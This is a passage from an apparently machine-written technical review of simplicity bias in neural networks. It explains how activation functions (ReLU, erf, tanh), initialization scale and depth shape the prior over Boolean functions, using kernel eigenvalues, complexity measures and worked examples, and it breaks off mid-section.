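# How activation functions, initialization scale and architecture change the simplicity bias of neural networks

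## What simplicity bias is and how it is measured

Simplicity bias is the tendency of a neural network to represent or learn functions that score as simple, on a stated measure, more often than a stated baseline would. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) describes it more loosely, as a tendency to favor simple functions over complex ones. Researchers are interested in it as one proposed explanation for why trained networks often generalize, meaning that they do well on new data. A modern network usually has many more adjustable numbers than training examples, so it can fit those examples in an enormous number of ways, most of which fail on new inputs. Simplicity bias is a kind of inductive bias, which *Neural Redshift* (Teney, Hartmann and colleagues, 2024) defines as an assumption about the target function that some part of the learning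 algorithm encodes. Its strength varies with the activation function, the size of the initial weights and the architecture, all of which an engineer chooses before training starts.

### From weights to functions

Multi-layer perceptrons, the simplest networks, process their input in layers. Each hidden layer takes a list of numbers x and returns φ(Wx + b), where the table W contains the weights, b contains the biases, and φ is the activation function, a fixed curve applied to each number separately. Each row of W, with its bias and φ, forms a unit. Without φ, a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single linear map. A common choice of φ is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. GELU is a smooth function with a similar shape. Tanh and erf are S-shaped curves that flatten out at −1 and 1, and some special-purpose networks use a sine wave. The architecture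 is the number of layers (depth), the number of units in each (width) and the wiring between them.

Before training, a program initializes the weights by drawing them at random from a distribution with a chosen scale. Teney and colleagues draw each weight uniformly from the interval between −s and s, where s = α√(6/(fan_in + fan_out)), and fan_in and fan_out are the numbers of inputs and outputs of the layer. The square root is a standard choice, and changing α, which is normally 1, makes all the weights larger or smaller. Yang and Salman (2019), in *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks*, instead draw from a normal distribution (a bell curve), divide by the square root of the number of inputs and multiply by a constant σ_w. Both α and σ_w set the initialization scale. Training then adjusts the weights, usually by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly takes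 a small batch of examples, calculates how the error on them responds to each weight, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error.

Once its weights are set, a network computes one function. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) call this mapping from weights to functions the parameter-function map in *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions*. For example, consider a single unit without a bias that takes three bits, each equal to −1 or +1, and returns the sign of w1x1 + w2x2 + w3x3. The weights (5, 1, 1) and (9, 2, −3) both make the unit copy the first bit, because the first term always outweighs the other two together. The weights (1, 1, 1) and (3, 4, 5) both give the majority function, which is +1 when at least two bits are +1. Many weight settings produce the same function, and some functions account for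 a much larger share of the possible settings than others.

No weights make this single unit compute parity, the product x1x2x3, which is +1 when an odd number of the bits are +1. A hidden layer can do it. Writing s for x1 + x2 + x3, three ReLU units give the exact answer:

x1x2x3 = ReLU(s + 3) − 2·ReLU(s + 1) + 2·ReLU(s − 1) − 1

A random network is an untrained one, with weights straight from the initialization. The probability that a random network computes the function f is the prior over functions, P(f). Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, write it as

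P(f) = ∫ 1[N(Θ) = f] P_par(Θ) dΘ

Here Θ is the set of all weights and biases, P_par is the distribution they are initialized from, and the bracket equals 1 if the network N with parameters Θ computes f and 0 otherwise. P(f) is therefore the probability that a randomly initialized network computes f.

The integral can be computed exactly for the single unit above. If its three weights are drawn independently from the same bell curve centered on zero, one weight is larger in magnitude than the other two combined in about 65 percent of draws, and the unit then copies or inverts a single bit. Six functions share that 65 percent equally, so "copy the first bit" has a P(f) of about 0.11. The other 35 percent is divided among majority and its seven variants with some inputs inverted, at about 0.04 each. Parity and the two constant functions have a P(f) of zero.

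Such a calculation is seldom possible for larger networks, so experimenters sample many weight settings and count how often each function appears. A sample of N networks cannot measure probabilities below 1/N, and a function that appears only once may be far rarer than that, so Valle Pérez and colleagues left such functions out of their plots. When the inputs are images instead of short bit strings, "the function" means the list of outputs on a fixed, finite set of images.

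### Three meanings of the term

Researchers use "simplicity bias" for three different things. One is a property of random networks, independent of data and optimizer, in which P(f) is higher for simple functions than it would be under a baseline. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) uses the term this way, for a preference that is present even before training.

Other work is about the order of learning. The functions a network passes through early in training tend to be simple, and the best-known version of this is spectral bias. *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2018) reported that ReLU networks learn the low frequencies of a target, meaning its slow, smooth variation, before the high ones. *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2022) defines this precisely. It splits the difference between the network's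 current function and the function that best fits the training data into waves of different frequencies. Spectral bias means that the coefficients of the low-frequency waves shrink faster during training than those of the high-frequency waves. The definition doesn't restrict the final function, so a network with spectral bias can still end up fitting every high frequency in the target.

The third usage is about that end point. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) defines simplicity bias as favoring simpler hypotheses even when more complex ones are equally compatible with the data. Functions that fit the training examples equally well can differ on other inputs, and the bias is the trained network's tendency to compute one of the simpler ones.

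A network can have some of these properties and not others. One that has memorized random labels computes a complicated function on those examples, even if its function was simple at initialization. Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022) therefore took separate measurements before training, during training, and once the training error was almost zero, in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*.

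An argument nonetheless links the function that training finds to the prior. Suppose training consisted of drawing random networks until one fitted every example in the training set S. The probability of ending at a function f that fits S would then be P(f)/P(S), where P(S) is the probability that a random network fits S. Since P(S) is the same for all these functions, only the prior P(f) would make some more likely than others. Mingard and colleagues cite an earlier comparison, over many data sets and architectures, in which SGD found functions with approximately these probabilities.

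*Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) argues that the noisy, finite steps of SGD can erase part of the structure from initialization. A measurement on random networks is therefore only a prediction about trained ones, and researchers need to check it for each kind of network.

Some authors also trace the order of learning to the prior. *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) attributes spectral bias to volume, because the weight settings that express high frequencies fill only a small part of the space of all settings. Teney and colleagues object that research on spectral bias does not separate the effects of the architecture from those of gradient descent, so they study untrained networks.

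### Four measures of complexity

In the most general sense, a function is simple if it has a short description. Kolmogorov complexity measures this as the length of the shortest computer program that prints the function's outputs. No algorithm can compute this length for every string of outputs, so experimenters use proxies.

Lempel-Ziv (LZ) complexity is a stand-in based on file compression. The experimenter writes a Boolean function's outputs for all 2^n inputs, in numerical order, as a string of zeros and ones. A compression algorithm then splits the string into "words", each the shortest stretch that it cannot copy from earlier in the string. Valle Pérez and colleagues average the number of words found reading forward and backward, then multiply by the base-2 logarithm of the string's length. A constant string scores just the logarithm. For "copy the first bit" on three-bit inputs, the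 string is 00001111, which splits into three words (0, 0001 and 111). Reading backward also gives three words, so the score is 3 × 3 = 9.

Valle Pérez and colleagues point out that the order in which the inputs are listed is not part of the function, but they judge its effect negligible when the order is simple. The effect is easy to see on strings as short as eight characters. "Copy the second bit" gives 00110011, which takes four words and scores 12, although it differs from "copy the first bit" only in how the inputs are numbered.

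One measure of simplicity is degree, which comes from the Fourier analysis of Boolean functions. O'Donnell (2021), a textbook on the subject, proves that any function of bits that equal −1 or +1 can be written in exactly one way as a sum of products of distinct bits, each multiplied by a coefficient. The degree of a term is the number of bits in its product. When the function's outputs are also −1 or +1, the squared coefficients add up to 1, so each squared coefficient is its term's share of the function's weight. The weight at a given degree is the total share of the terms of that degree, and functions with more weight at low degrees count as simpler.

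The average sensitivity of a function on n-bit inputs is the number of single-bit flips that change its output, averaged over all inputs. It lies between 0 and n. Bhattamishra and colleagues divide it by n to compare inputs of different lengths, which gives the probability that flipping one random bit of a random input changes the output.

Four functions of three bits show how the measures behave. In the strings below, 0 stands for −1 and 1 for +1.

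| Function | Outputs, 000 to 111 | Expansion | Weight by degree | Average sensitivity | LZ complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 11111111 | 1 | all at 0 | 0 | 3 |
| First bit | 00001111 | x1 | all at 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Majority | 00010111 | ½(x1 + x2 + x3 − x1x2x3) | ¾ at 1, ¼ at 3 | 1.5 | 12 |
| Parity | 01101001 | x1x2x3 | all at 3 | 3 | 15 |

Flipping a single input bit never changes the output of the constant function and always changes the output of parity. For the first-bit function, exactly one of the three possible flips changes the output, whatever the input. For majority, no single flip changes the output at 000 or 111. Each of the other six inputs has two matching bits, and flipping either of them changes the output. That makes 12 output-changing flips over 8 inputs, an average of 1.5 per input.

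The expansion of majority is easy to verify. With three bits at +1 it gives ½(3 − 1) = 1. With two at +1 and one at −1, the sum of the bits is 1 and their product is −1, so it gives ½(1 + 1) = 1. Reversing all three bits reverses the sign of every term, which covers the remaining cases. Each of the four coefficients is ½ in size and contributes ¼ of the weight, three of these quarters at degree 1 and one at degree 3. (Lecture notes by O'Donnell (2012), in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, print one half for each degree, which the squared coefficients show to be a slip.)

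O'Donnell proves in his textbook that a function's average sensitivity equals its average degree, with each degree counted by its weight. For majority this gives 1 × ¾ + 3 × ¼ = 1.5, which matches the direct count. The full distribution over degrees carries more information than its average. Majority and parity both contain a term of degree 3, but majority is mostly a plain sum of its inputs, with the degree-3 term as a minor correction.

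Networks with real-valued inputs require a fourth measure, Fourier frequency. Teney and colleagues evaluate a network on a regular grid of points, decompose its outputs into sine waves, and average the waves' frequencies, weighted by their coefficients. The average is low when the output varies slowly across the grid and high when it looks like static. Yang and Salman treat degree as the counterpart of frequency for bit strings, but acknowledge that it is an imperfect notion of complexity.

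Valle Pérez and colleagues compared several complexity measures on the same sample of Boolean functions and found that they correlate but capture different regularities. Parity, the standard example of a disagreement, has the highest possible degree and sensitivity, yet the very short description "report whether the number of ones is odd" defines it at any input length. Bhattamishra and colleagues note that functions of low sensitivity have low Kolmogorov complexity, but the converse can fail. A network that rarely computes parity therefore has a bias toward low sensitivity, but not necessarily toward short descriptions.

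### The uniform baseline

The single unit described earlier copies the first bit in about 11 percent of random draws. The usual baseline for comparison is a uniform draw, which gives every possible function the same chance and amounts to tossing a fair coin for every output. A function of n bits assigns one of two outputs to each of 2^n inputs, so there are 2^(2^n) such functions, which is 256 for three bits and about 3 × 10^38 for seven. On three bits, each function therefore has a probability of 1/256, or about 0.4 percent, under the uniform draw, and the unit's 11 percent is about 28 times as high. Here, a network is "biased" when its P(f) differs from the uniform draw.

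A function drawn uniformly at random is almost always complex once n is more than a few bits, because there are far fewer short descriptions than long ones. The other measures give more specific benchmarks. Flipping an input bit of such a function changes the output half of the time on average, so the expected average sensitivity is n/2, and Bhattamishra and colleagues observe that the normalized value clusters around ½. The expected weight is the same for every product of bits, and most products involve about half of the bits, so most of the weight falls near degree n/2. On three bits, the expected average sensitivity is 1.5, the same as that of majority. By this measure, the function that returns the first bit is simpler than the average random function, and parity is more complex.

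The comparison is only fair if the network could have computed the other functions. Part of the single unit's apparent bias arises because it cannot compute parity with any choice of weights. Valle Pérez and colleagues guarded against this problem by checking that the network they sampled could express almost all functions of its seven input bits. With real-valued inputs, there are infinitely many functions and no equally obvious way to sample them uniformly. For comparison, Teney and colleagues built a network whose random functions contain all frequencies equally.

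### Why the design of the network matters

Valle Pérez and colleagues found simplicity bias in random ReLU networks and proposed it as the fundamental reason why deep networks generalize. Yang and Salman then asked whether the bias holds for any architecture and concluded that it is not universal, as Teney and colleagues later did. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) reviews findings that the activation function, the initialization scale and the choice of a transformer or a recurrent network affect either the bias or the solution that training reaches. If the prior P(f) changes with such choices, an account of generalization that rests on it applies only to networks whose prior has the right shape. Researchers can then also test the account by deliberately changing the prior and checking whether generalization changes with it.

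## ReLU and erf networks sampled at random on seven-bit inputs

Valle Pérez and colleagues based their case for simplicity bias on a small ReLU network with seven input bits, two hidden layers of 40 units each and one output, which counts as 1 if positive and 0 otherwise. They sampled up to 10 billion settings of its weights and biases. Some functions appeared many times, although a sample of that size would almost certainly contain no repeats if all 2^128 functions were equally likely. The function ranked r by frequency had a probability close to 1/(r ln 2^128), or about 1/(89r), a formula with no fitted constants. If the formula also holds for functions too rare to sample, the most and least likely functions differ in probability by about 39 orders of magnitude.

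All of the high-probability functions had low LZ complexity. The researchers expected this from a bound in algorithmic information theory:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

Here K(f) is the estimated complexity of f, and a and b depend on the network but not on f. The bound holds because a likely function has a short description. Anyone who knows the network's design can list its functions from most to least likely and identify each by its position in the list. Likely functions come early, so their positions are small numbers, which are short to write down. The argument implies that any bias must favor simple functions, but Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that it does not prove that a network is biased.

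They also tried normal and uniform weight distributions with several variances, which barely changed the ranking curve, but all of these networks used ReLU. Yang and Salman repeated the experiment with 10,000 draws per network, the same two layers of 40 units, and input bits of −1 or +1. With ReLU, a single function accounted for more than 10 percent of the draws. With erf, the ranking curve flattened as they increased the weight variance σ_w², and at σ_w² = 4 no function appeared twice.

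The original experiment used input bits equal to 0 or 1, which makes a network slightly more likely to compute simple functions. A 0/1 bit is half of a ±1 bit plus a constant ½, so using 0/1 bits instead of ±1 bits amounts to shrinking the first-layer weights and adding an extra bias term. Yang and Salman reran their comparison with 0/1 bits and saw the same contrast between ReLU and erf.

A sample of 10,000 functions without repeats rules out any very common function, but it doesn't rule out bias. If a network produced only a trillion simple functions out of the 3 × 10^38 possible, 10,000 draws would still almost never include a repeat. Yang and Salman therefore also calculated the distribution of random functions directly, for networks with very wide layers.

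### The conjugate kernel

Each unit sums many independent random contributions, so the distribution of its input approaches a normal distribution as the previous layer gets wider. In the infinite-width limit, the network's outputs on any set of inputs are jointly normal with mean zero, so their distribution depends only on the covariance between each pair of outputs. The conjugate kernel gives this covariance for any two inputs x and x′.

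The calculation goes layer by layer. Writing n for the number of input bits and σ_b² for the variance of the biases, the first layer has

Σ¹(x, x′) = σ_w² (x·x′)/n + σ_b²

and each later layer has

Σˡ(x, x′) = σ_w² E[φ(u)φ(u′)] + σ_b²

where u and u′ are normal variables with the variances and covariance from the layer before, and E denotes the average. The same reasoning gives both lines. Two weighted sums that share their random weights have a covariance proportional to the average product of the numbers being weighted. In the first layer these numbers are the input bits, and in later layers they are the outputs of the activation function.

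With ±1 bits, x·x′/n equals 1 − 2h/n, where h is the number of bits in which the two inputs differ. All inputs then have the same variance q, and only their correlation c depends on the pair. The average has a closed form for both activation functions:

ReLU: E[φ(u)φ(u′)] = (q/2π) (√(1 − c²) + (π − arccos c) c)

erf: E[φ(u)φ(u′)] = (2/π) arcsin(qc/(q + ½))

A network with two hidden layers takes three steps, because the output is one more weighted sum.

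### Reading the bias from the eigenvalues

Yang and Salman prove that on ±1 inputs, the eigenfunctions of this kernel are the products of distinct bits from the Fourier expansion, and that the eigenvalue μ_k depends only on the product's degree k. This eigenvalue is the average, over all inputs x, of a degree-k product's value at x times the kernel between x and the input whose bits are all +1. Before the cutoff to two values, a random wide network's output is therefore a weighted sum of all 128 products of the seven input bits, with independent normal coefficients that have variance μ_k at degree k.

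There are C(7,k) products of degree k, the number of ways to choose k bits out of seven, so the degree's share of the total variance is

C(7,k) μ_k / Σ_j C(7,j) μ_j

If one degree has nearly all the variance, a typical random network looks like a function of that degree. If all 128 coefficients have the same variance, the outputs on different inputs are independent ("white noise"), and thresholding them gives the uniform baseline.

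The share of the constant functions is the easiest to calculate. The product of no bits is always 1, so μ_0 is the average covariance between the outputs for two randomly chosen inputs, and the constants' share is the average correlation. For the ReLU network with σ_w² = σ_b² = 2, the output correlation is 0.94 for inputs that differ in one bit and 0.73 for inputs that differ in all seven. The average is 0.84, consistent with the more than 80 percent that Yang and Salman report. Most of the output is therefore a single random number shared by all inputs, and the cutoff often removes the small differences between their outputs. The function that made up more than 10 percent of Yang and Salman's draws is almost certainly one of the two constants.

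The same recursion gives the following shares of the variance, in percent, for five cases on seven ±1 bits. Rounding makes some rows add up to 99.

| Network | Constants | Degree 1 | Degree 2 | Degree 3 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, 2 hidden layers, σ_w² = σ_b² = 2 | 84 | 13 | 2 | 1 |
| ReLU, 2 hidden layers, no biases | 51 | 31 | 13 | 4 |
| erf, 2 hidden layers, σ_w² = 4, no biases | 0 | 77 | 0 | 23 |
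| erf, 32 hidden layers, σ_w² = 4, no biases | 0 | 11 | 0 | 89 |
| White noise over all functions | 1 | 5 | 16 | 77 |

The even degrees vanish for erf without biases because erf is an odd function, meaning that reversing the sign of its input reverses the sign of its output. Flipping all the input bits therefore reverses the sign of the network's output, and only products of an odd number of bits change sign in this way.

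The third row shows that a network can produce few repeats and still have a strong simplicity bias. The two-layer erf network puts 77 percent of its variance on degree 1, seven times as much as white noise over odd functions would, so it is still strongly biased toward functions close to a weighted sum of the bits. It produces few repeats because seven independent coefficients share this variance and can combine in many ways. The ReLU network produces more because one coefficient has most of the variance, and only the sign of that coefficient matters after the cutoff.

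At 32 layers, the erf network no longer has a simplicity bias. Yang and Salman found that all its nonzero eigenvalues were equal, which makes every odd Boolean function equally likely.

### Ordered and chaotic regimes

Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, had already worked out how depth affects a pair of inputs to a wide random network. They tracked the variance q of a unit's input and the correlation c between the two network inputs from layer to layer. In their tanh networks, q settled at a fixed value q* within about four layers. After that, c in each layer is a fixed function of c in the layer before.

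This curve always passes through c = 1, because identical inputs stay identical. What happens to nearly identical inputs depends on its slope there:

χ_1 = σ_w² E[φ′(√q* z)²]

where z is a standard normal variable and φ′ is the slope of the activation function. If χ_1 is below 1, nearby inputs become more alike in each layer, and the network is in the ordered regime. If χ_1 is above 1, they move apart, and the network is in the chaotic regime. Larger weights raise χ_1. Biases work against them, because a bias adds the same amount for every input.

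For erf with σ_w² = 4 and no biases, each layer maps the variance q to (8/π) arcsin(q/(q + ½)). The variance starts at 4, falls to 2.79 and then 2.58, and settles at q* ≈ 2.51. The slope of the correlation map at c = 1 is 16/(π√(1 + 4q*)), or about 1.53, so the network is chaotic, and the squared size of a tiny difference between two inputs grows by about 50% in each layer. The slope at c = 0 is about 0.85, so weak correlations shrink toward zero.

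Two inputs that differ in one of seven bits start with a correlation of 0.71. It falls to 0.63 after one hidden layer, 0.56 after two, 0.42 after four, 0.23 after eight and about 0.004 after 32. The shallow erf network keeps most of its simplicity bias because two layers are too few for the chaotic regime to have much effect. Poole and colleagues likewise found that correlations in tanh networks typically need about 20 layers to settle.

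The result is white noise because, after many layers, each input has covariance q* with itself, −q* with its exact opposite, and almost zero with the other 126 inputs. Only two terms therefore matter in the average that defines μ_k. They cancel for a product of an even number of bits and add up to 2q*/128 for a product of any odd number of bits.

Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019) gave this explanation for the erf result in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*. (They give the setting as σ_w = 4 instead of σ_w² = 4, but both values are chaotic.) They also sampled tanh networks in each regime. The simplicity bias weakened with depth in the chaotic networks, while constant functions became even more likely in ordered networks with large bias terms. Extreme depth therefore makes such networks useless, with either no simplicity bias or far too much.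 *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) describes a prior sharply skewed toward simple functions as typical of common networks, and cites evidence that chaotic settings weaken the skew.

Practitioners are also unlikely to use the white-noise network. Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016) showed in *Deep Information Propagation* that chaotic networks have exploding gradients, meaning that the training signal grows out of control as it passes back through the layers. They argue that very deep networks can learn only when their settings are close to the border between the regimes. A 32-layer network with a slope of 1.53 is far from that border.

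### Why the scale of the weights hardly matters for ReLU

ReLU has no comparable chaotic regime. For any positive number a, ReLU(az) = a·ReLU(z). Multiplying all the weights of a bias-free network by a therefore multiplies the inputs to the first layer of ReLUs by a, those to the second by a², and so on. The final output is scaled by a positive factor and keeps its sign, so each random network computes the same Boolean function as before, at any width, and P(f) does not change.

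The kernel gives the same answer. Without biases, σ_w² and q multiply the ReLU formula as a whole and cancel when variances become correlations. What remains is a fixed map,

c → (√(1 − c²) + (π − arccos c) c)/π

The eigenvalues all change by the same factor, so each degree's share stays the same. In the erf formula, q is inside the arcsine and cannot cancel, because large inputs fall where erf is nearly flat.

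With biases, the cancellation is no longer exact. Yang and Salman state that for ReLU the shares depend only on the ratio σ_b²/σ_w², but this does not follow from their own recursion for networks with hidden layers. In the two-layer network, raising both variances from 2 to 8 leaves the ratio unchanged but lowers the constants' share from 84 to 73 percent. This happens because larger weights amplify the signal from earlier layers, so the biases added later contribute relatively less.

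The effect is still much smaller than in erf networks. The robustness check by Valle Pérez and colleagues is less informative than it seemed, since they varied the weight variance only in networks that hardly respond to it. Their comparison of normal and uniform weights has a similar limitation, because the kernel of a wide network depends on the variance of the weights but not on the shape of their distribution.

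### What holds for every activation function

One form of simplicity bias survives in all of these networks. Yang and Salman prove that for a very wide multi-layer perceptron on ±1 inputs, whatever its activation function, depth and variances,

μ_0 ≥ μ_2 ≥ μ_4 ≥ … and μ_1 ≥ μ_3 ≥ μ_5 ≥ …

Therefore, no choice of settings can make such a network give the product x1x2x3 a larger variance than the single bit x1. More generally, among products of the same kind (odd or even), a random perceptron can give complex products as much variance as simple ones, but not more.

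The theorem is weak because it allows equality, so even white noise satisfies it. It also concerns individual products, and the middle degrees have far more of them. In the 32-layer erf network, all 64 odd products have the same variance. Seven of them have degree 1 and 35 have degree 3, so degree 3 has 55 percent of the total variance and degree 1 only 11 percent.

### How much of the ReLU result is a preference for constants

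A network that gives nearly every input the same answer scores as simple on almost any measure. Since constants dominate the ReLU spectrum, the bias could consist mostly of this one habit. In their 2019 paper, Mingard and colleagues study it through the entropy of a function,

H(f) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

where p is the fraction of inputs for which the output is 1. Entropy is 0 for a constant and 1 for a function that gives each answer equally often. It is a crude measure of complexity. "Copy the last bit" has the output string 01010101…, which has the highest possible entropy but is very easy to compress.

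They consider a single unit with n input bits equal to 0 or 1, no bias, and a weight distribution that is symmetric around zero. Let T be the number of inputs for which the unit outputs 1. They prove that every value of T from 0 to 2^n − 1 has probability 2^−n. The proof fixes the sizes of the weights and varies their signs. All 2^n choices of signs are equally likely, and each gives a different T, whatever the sizes. With sizes 4, 2 and 1, for example, the signs (+,+,+) give T = 7, (+,+,−) give 6, and (+,−,+) give 5, down to 0 for (−,−,−).

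A flat distribution over T strongly favors individual low-entropy functions, because few functions have an extreme T. With seven inputs, only "always 0" has T = 0, so it has probability 1/128. Seven functions have T = 1, and each has probability 1/896. Far more functions share the 1/128 at each middle value of T.

The result depends on how the bits are coded. With ±1 inputs and no bias, opposite inputs always get opposite outputs, so T is exactly half the number of inputs. Mingard and colleagues call this the only exception they found to the low-entropy bias in ReLU networks and single units. The exception soon disappears when they add ReLU layers or use larger biases.

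Some bias remains among functions with the same entropy. When Mingard and colleagues looked only at the seven-input unit's balanced functions, which output exactly as many ones as zeros, the seven most frequent were those that copy a single bit. Valle Pérez and colleagues found a related effect when they trained networks with two hidden layers of 20 units on balanced target functions. The error was higher for targets with greater LZ complexity.

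The eigenvalues can be used to divide the ReLU network's simplicity bias roughly into a preference for constants and a preference for simple non-constant functions. With σ_w² = σ_b² = 2, constants account for 84 percent of the variance. About four fifths of the remaining 16 percent is at degree 1, compared with 6 percent for white noise with its constant part removed. The preference for constants is thus the larger part of the bias, but the network also strongly favors outputs that depend on the bits one at a time. The constants' share is partly due to the network's bias terms, and it drops to 51 percent without them.

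Mingard and colleagues also found the low-entropy bias on images. They sampled convolutional ReLU networks, which scan an image with small filters, on sets of 100 handwritten digits or small photographs, and lopsided outputs were again common. Francazi, Lucchi and Baity-Jesi (2023) prove in *Initial Guessing Bias* that an untrained classifier can assign all its inputs to one class, and that the activation function, depth, pooling layers and data preprocessing all influence whether it does.

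### Depth

Adding layers to a ReLU network strengthens its preference for constant functions. The map for c given above raises every correlation below 1. Two inputs with a correlation of 0 reach 0.32 after one hidden layer, 0.49 after two, 0.60 after three and 0.68 after four. Mingard and colleagues use this to prove that, in the limit of infinite width, each added ReLU layer lowers the average entropy of a random network's function, for any set of inputs that are not already perfectly correlated. The theorem holds for networks with no biases or large biases. With small biases, it holds only beyond a certain depth.

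The correlation c converges to 1, but slowly, because the slope of the map at c = 1 is exactly 1. *Critical initialisation for deep signal propagation in noisy rectifier neural networks* (2018) reports that all inputs to a deep random ReLU network end up perfectly correlated, even with the weight scale that best preserves signals. *Spectral complexity of deep neural networks* (2024) found the same tendency for inputs on a sphere, where at least 99 percent of a deep ReLU network's variance lay in the one or two lowest frequencies.

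Valle Pérez and colleagues compared networks with zero, one, two, five and eight hidden layers of 40 units each. Complex functions became more common as the number of layers rose from zero to two, probably because the larger networks could express more functions. Adding more layers shifted the distribution back toward simple functions.

The kernel shows a similar rise and fall for individual degrees. A network without hidden layers or biases is a weighted sum of its input bits, so all of its variance is at degree 1. Adding one ReLU layer moves 34 percent of the variance to the constant term and 15 percent to degree 2. A second layer raises the constant term's share to 51 percent and lowers degree 2's share to 13 percent, while the combined share of degrees above 2 still grows, from 1 percent to 4 percent.

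Yang and Salman mapped this pattern for networks with 128-bit inputs and up to 128 hidden layers. Each degree's share peaked at a particular depth, and higher degrees peaked in deeper networks. For erf networks, the pattern held separately among odd degrees and among even degrees, and depth had a much stronger effect than for ReLU networks.

They then tested whether the optimal depth also matters for learning. Their ReLU networks had layers of 1,000 units, and each target was a random sum of ten products of the same degree, which ranged from 0 to 3 across targets. When they trained only the last layer, the case the conjugate kernel describes, the depth with the lowest error increased with the degree of the target. On standard datasets of digits and photographs, the best depth was one hidden layer when they trained only the last layer and about five when they trained all layers. A degree's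 share of the variance predicted the error only roughly, and the relationship differed between degrees and between the two ways of training.

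## Tanh networks with small and large random weights

If simplicity bias explains generalization, weakening it without changing the architecture should make a network generalize worse. Larger initial weights make tanh networks chaotic, which weakens their simplicity bias, but hardly affect the bias of ReLU networks. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), the published version of a 2023 preprint, Mingard, Rees and colleagues therefore varied the bias by changing the initialization scale of tanh networks.

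Their network took seven input bits and had 10 layers of 40 units, enough to express every Boolean function of those bits. They drew the weights from a normal distribution with σ_w between 1 and 8, and estimated P(f) from 10^8 random networks. At σ_w = 1, P(f) resembled that of a ReLU network. The simplicity bias weakened as σ_w increased.

They then trained networks with σ_w = 1 and σ_w = 8 on target functions of varying LZ complexity. Using a variant of SGD, they trained each network on 64 of the 128 inputs until it got all 64 right, then measured its error on the other 64. They repeated this from 1,000 random initializations. For comparison, they included an unbiased learner, which picks at random from the 2^64 functions that fit the training examples and so does no better than chance on the other inputs.

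On simple targets, the σ_w = 8 networks made many more errors than the σ_w = 1 networks. The difference shrank as the targets became more complex, and both did poorly on very complex ones. The σ_w = 1 networks usually learned a function simpler than the target, while the σ_w = 8 networks usually learned a more complex one. No learner can do better than an unbiased one when averaged over all possible targets, so the advantage of the σ_w = 1 networks depends on the targets being simple.

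### Why a bias of 10^25 is too weak

The σ_w = 8 network still has a large simplicity bias, so its poor performance on simple targets is surprising. Mingard and colleagues estimate that its simplest functions are about 10^25 times as likely as the average function.

Simple functions can be far more likely than average and still rarely appear, because there are so many complex functions. The average probability of a function is 2^−128, or about 3 × 10^−39, so a function 10^25 times as likely appears only about once in 30 trillion draws. That is far too rare to measure directly with a sample of 10^8. Functions with this probability would account for most of the draws only if there were tens of trillions of them, and very few functions are that simple. In the ReLU networks that Valle Pérez and colleagues sampled, by contrast, the most common function appeared in roughly one draw in 90, which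 makes it about 10^36 times as likely as the average.

More generally, two exponentials compete. There are 2^K computer programs that are K bits long, and each prints at most one list of outputs, so the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If the probability of each one is proportional to 2^(−aK), their combined probability is

P(K) ∝ 2^K × 2^(−aK) = 2^((1−a)K)

The table works this out for two values of a, leaving out the constant of proportionality.

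| | Complexity 50 | Complexity 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of functions | 2^50 | 2^100 |
| Weight of each function, a = 1 | 2^−50 | 2^−100 |
| Combined weight, a = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Weight of each function, a = 0.8 | 2^−40 | 2^−80 |
| Combined weight, a = 0.8 | 1,024 | 1,048,576 |

With a = 1, the exponentials cancel and every level of complexity is equally likely. With a = 0.8, a single function of complexity 50 is about a trillion times as likely as a single function of complexity 100. But a randomly drawn function is 1,024 times as likely to have complexity 100 as complexity 50, because far more functions have complexity 100.

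The 10^25 estimate, or about 2^83, gives a rough value of a for the σ_w = 8 network. If the probability falls by that factor over a range of 128 bits of complexity, a is about 0.65, and P(K) grows about elevenfold with every 10 bits.

These calculations assume that the probability falls exactly exponentially. Algorithmic information theory gives only an upper bound on P(f), and LZ scores are not program lengths in bits. Mingard and colleagues therefore also measured P(K) directly, by grouping their sampled functions according to LZ complexity. P(K) was nearly flat at σ_w = 1 and rose steeply with complexity at σ_w = 8.

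A further experiment used 100 training inputs and excluded every function with a complexity above a limit K_M. The error was lowest when K_M equaled the complexity of the target. Raising the limit further increased the unbiased learner's error in proportion to K_M, as learning theory predicts. Under a standard bound, a learner that fits m examples has an error of at most about ln(N)/m, where N is the number of functions it can choose from. With N = 2^K_M and m = 100, the bound is 0.14 for a limit of 20 bits and 0.49, about the same as guessing, for a limit of 70 bits.

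Raising the limit hardly affected the σ_w = 1 network, which seldom produces complex functions anyway. In 10,000 samples, its solutions had complexities of at most about 70, compared with at least about 70 for the σ_w = 8 network.

### Predicting the result of training from the prior

The initialization scale also affects training, for example by changing the size of the gradients, so the higher error at σ_w = 8 could have a cause other than the prior. To address this, Mingard and colleagues tried using only the prior and the data to predict what training would find.

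They assumed that training ends at each function f that fits the training set S with probability P(f)/P(S), as random sampling would. Averaged over training sets of m examples, this probability is approximately

P(f) (1 − ε(f))^m / ⟨P(S)⟩

Here ε(f) is the fraction of all inputs on which f differs from the target, and ⟨P(S)⟩ is the average of P(S) over training sets. The factor (1 − ε(f))^m is the probability that m random examples reveal none of the differences. For m = 64, it is 0.61 for a function that is wrong on one of the 128 inputs, about 0.001 for a function that is wrong on 10 percent of them, and 5 × 10^−20 for one that is wrong on half. (The formula allows the same input to be drawn twice. With 64 distinct inputs, the first of these probabilities is exactly one half.)

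There are too many functions to calculate this for each, so the researchers grouped them by complexity:

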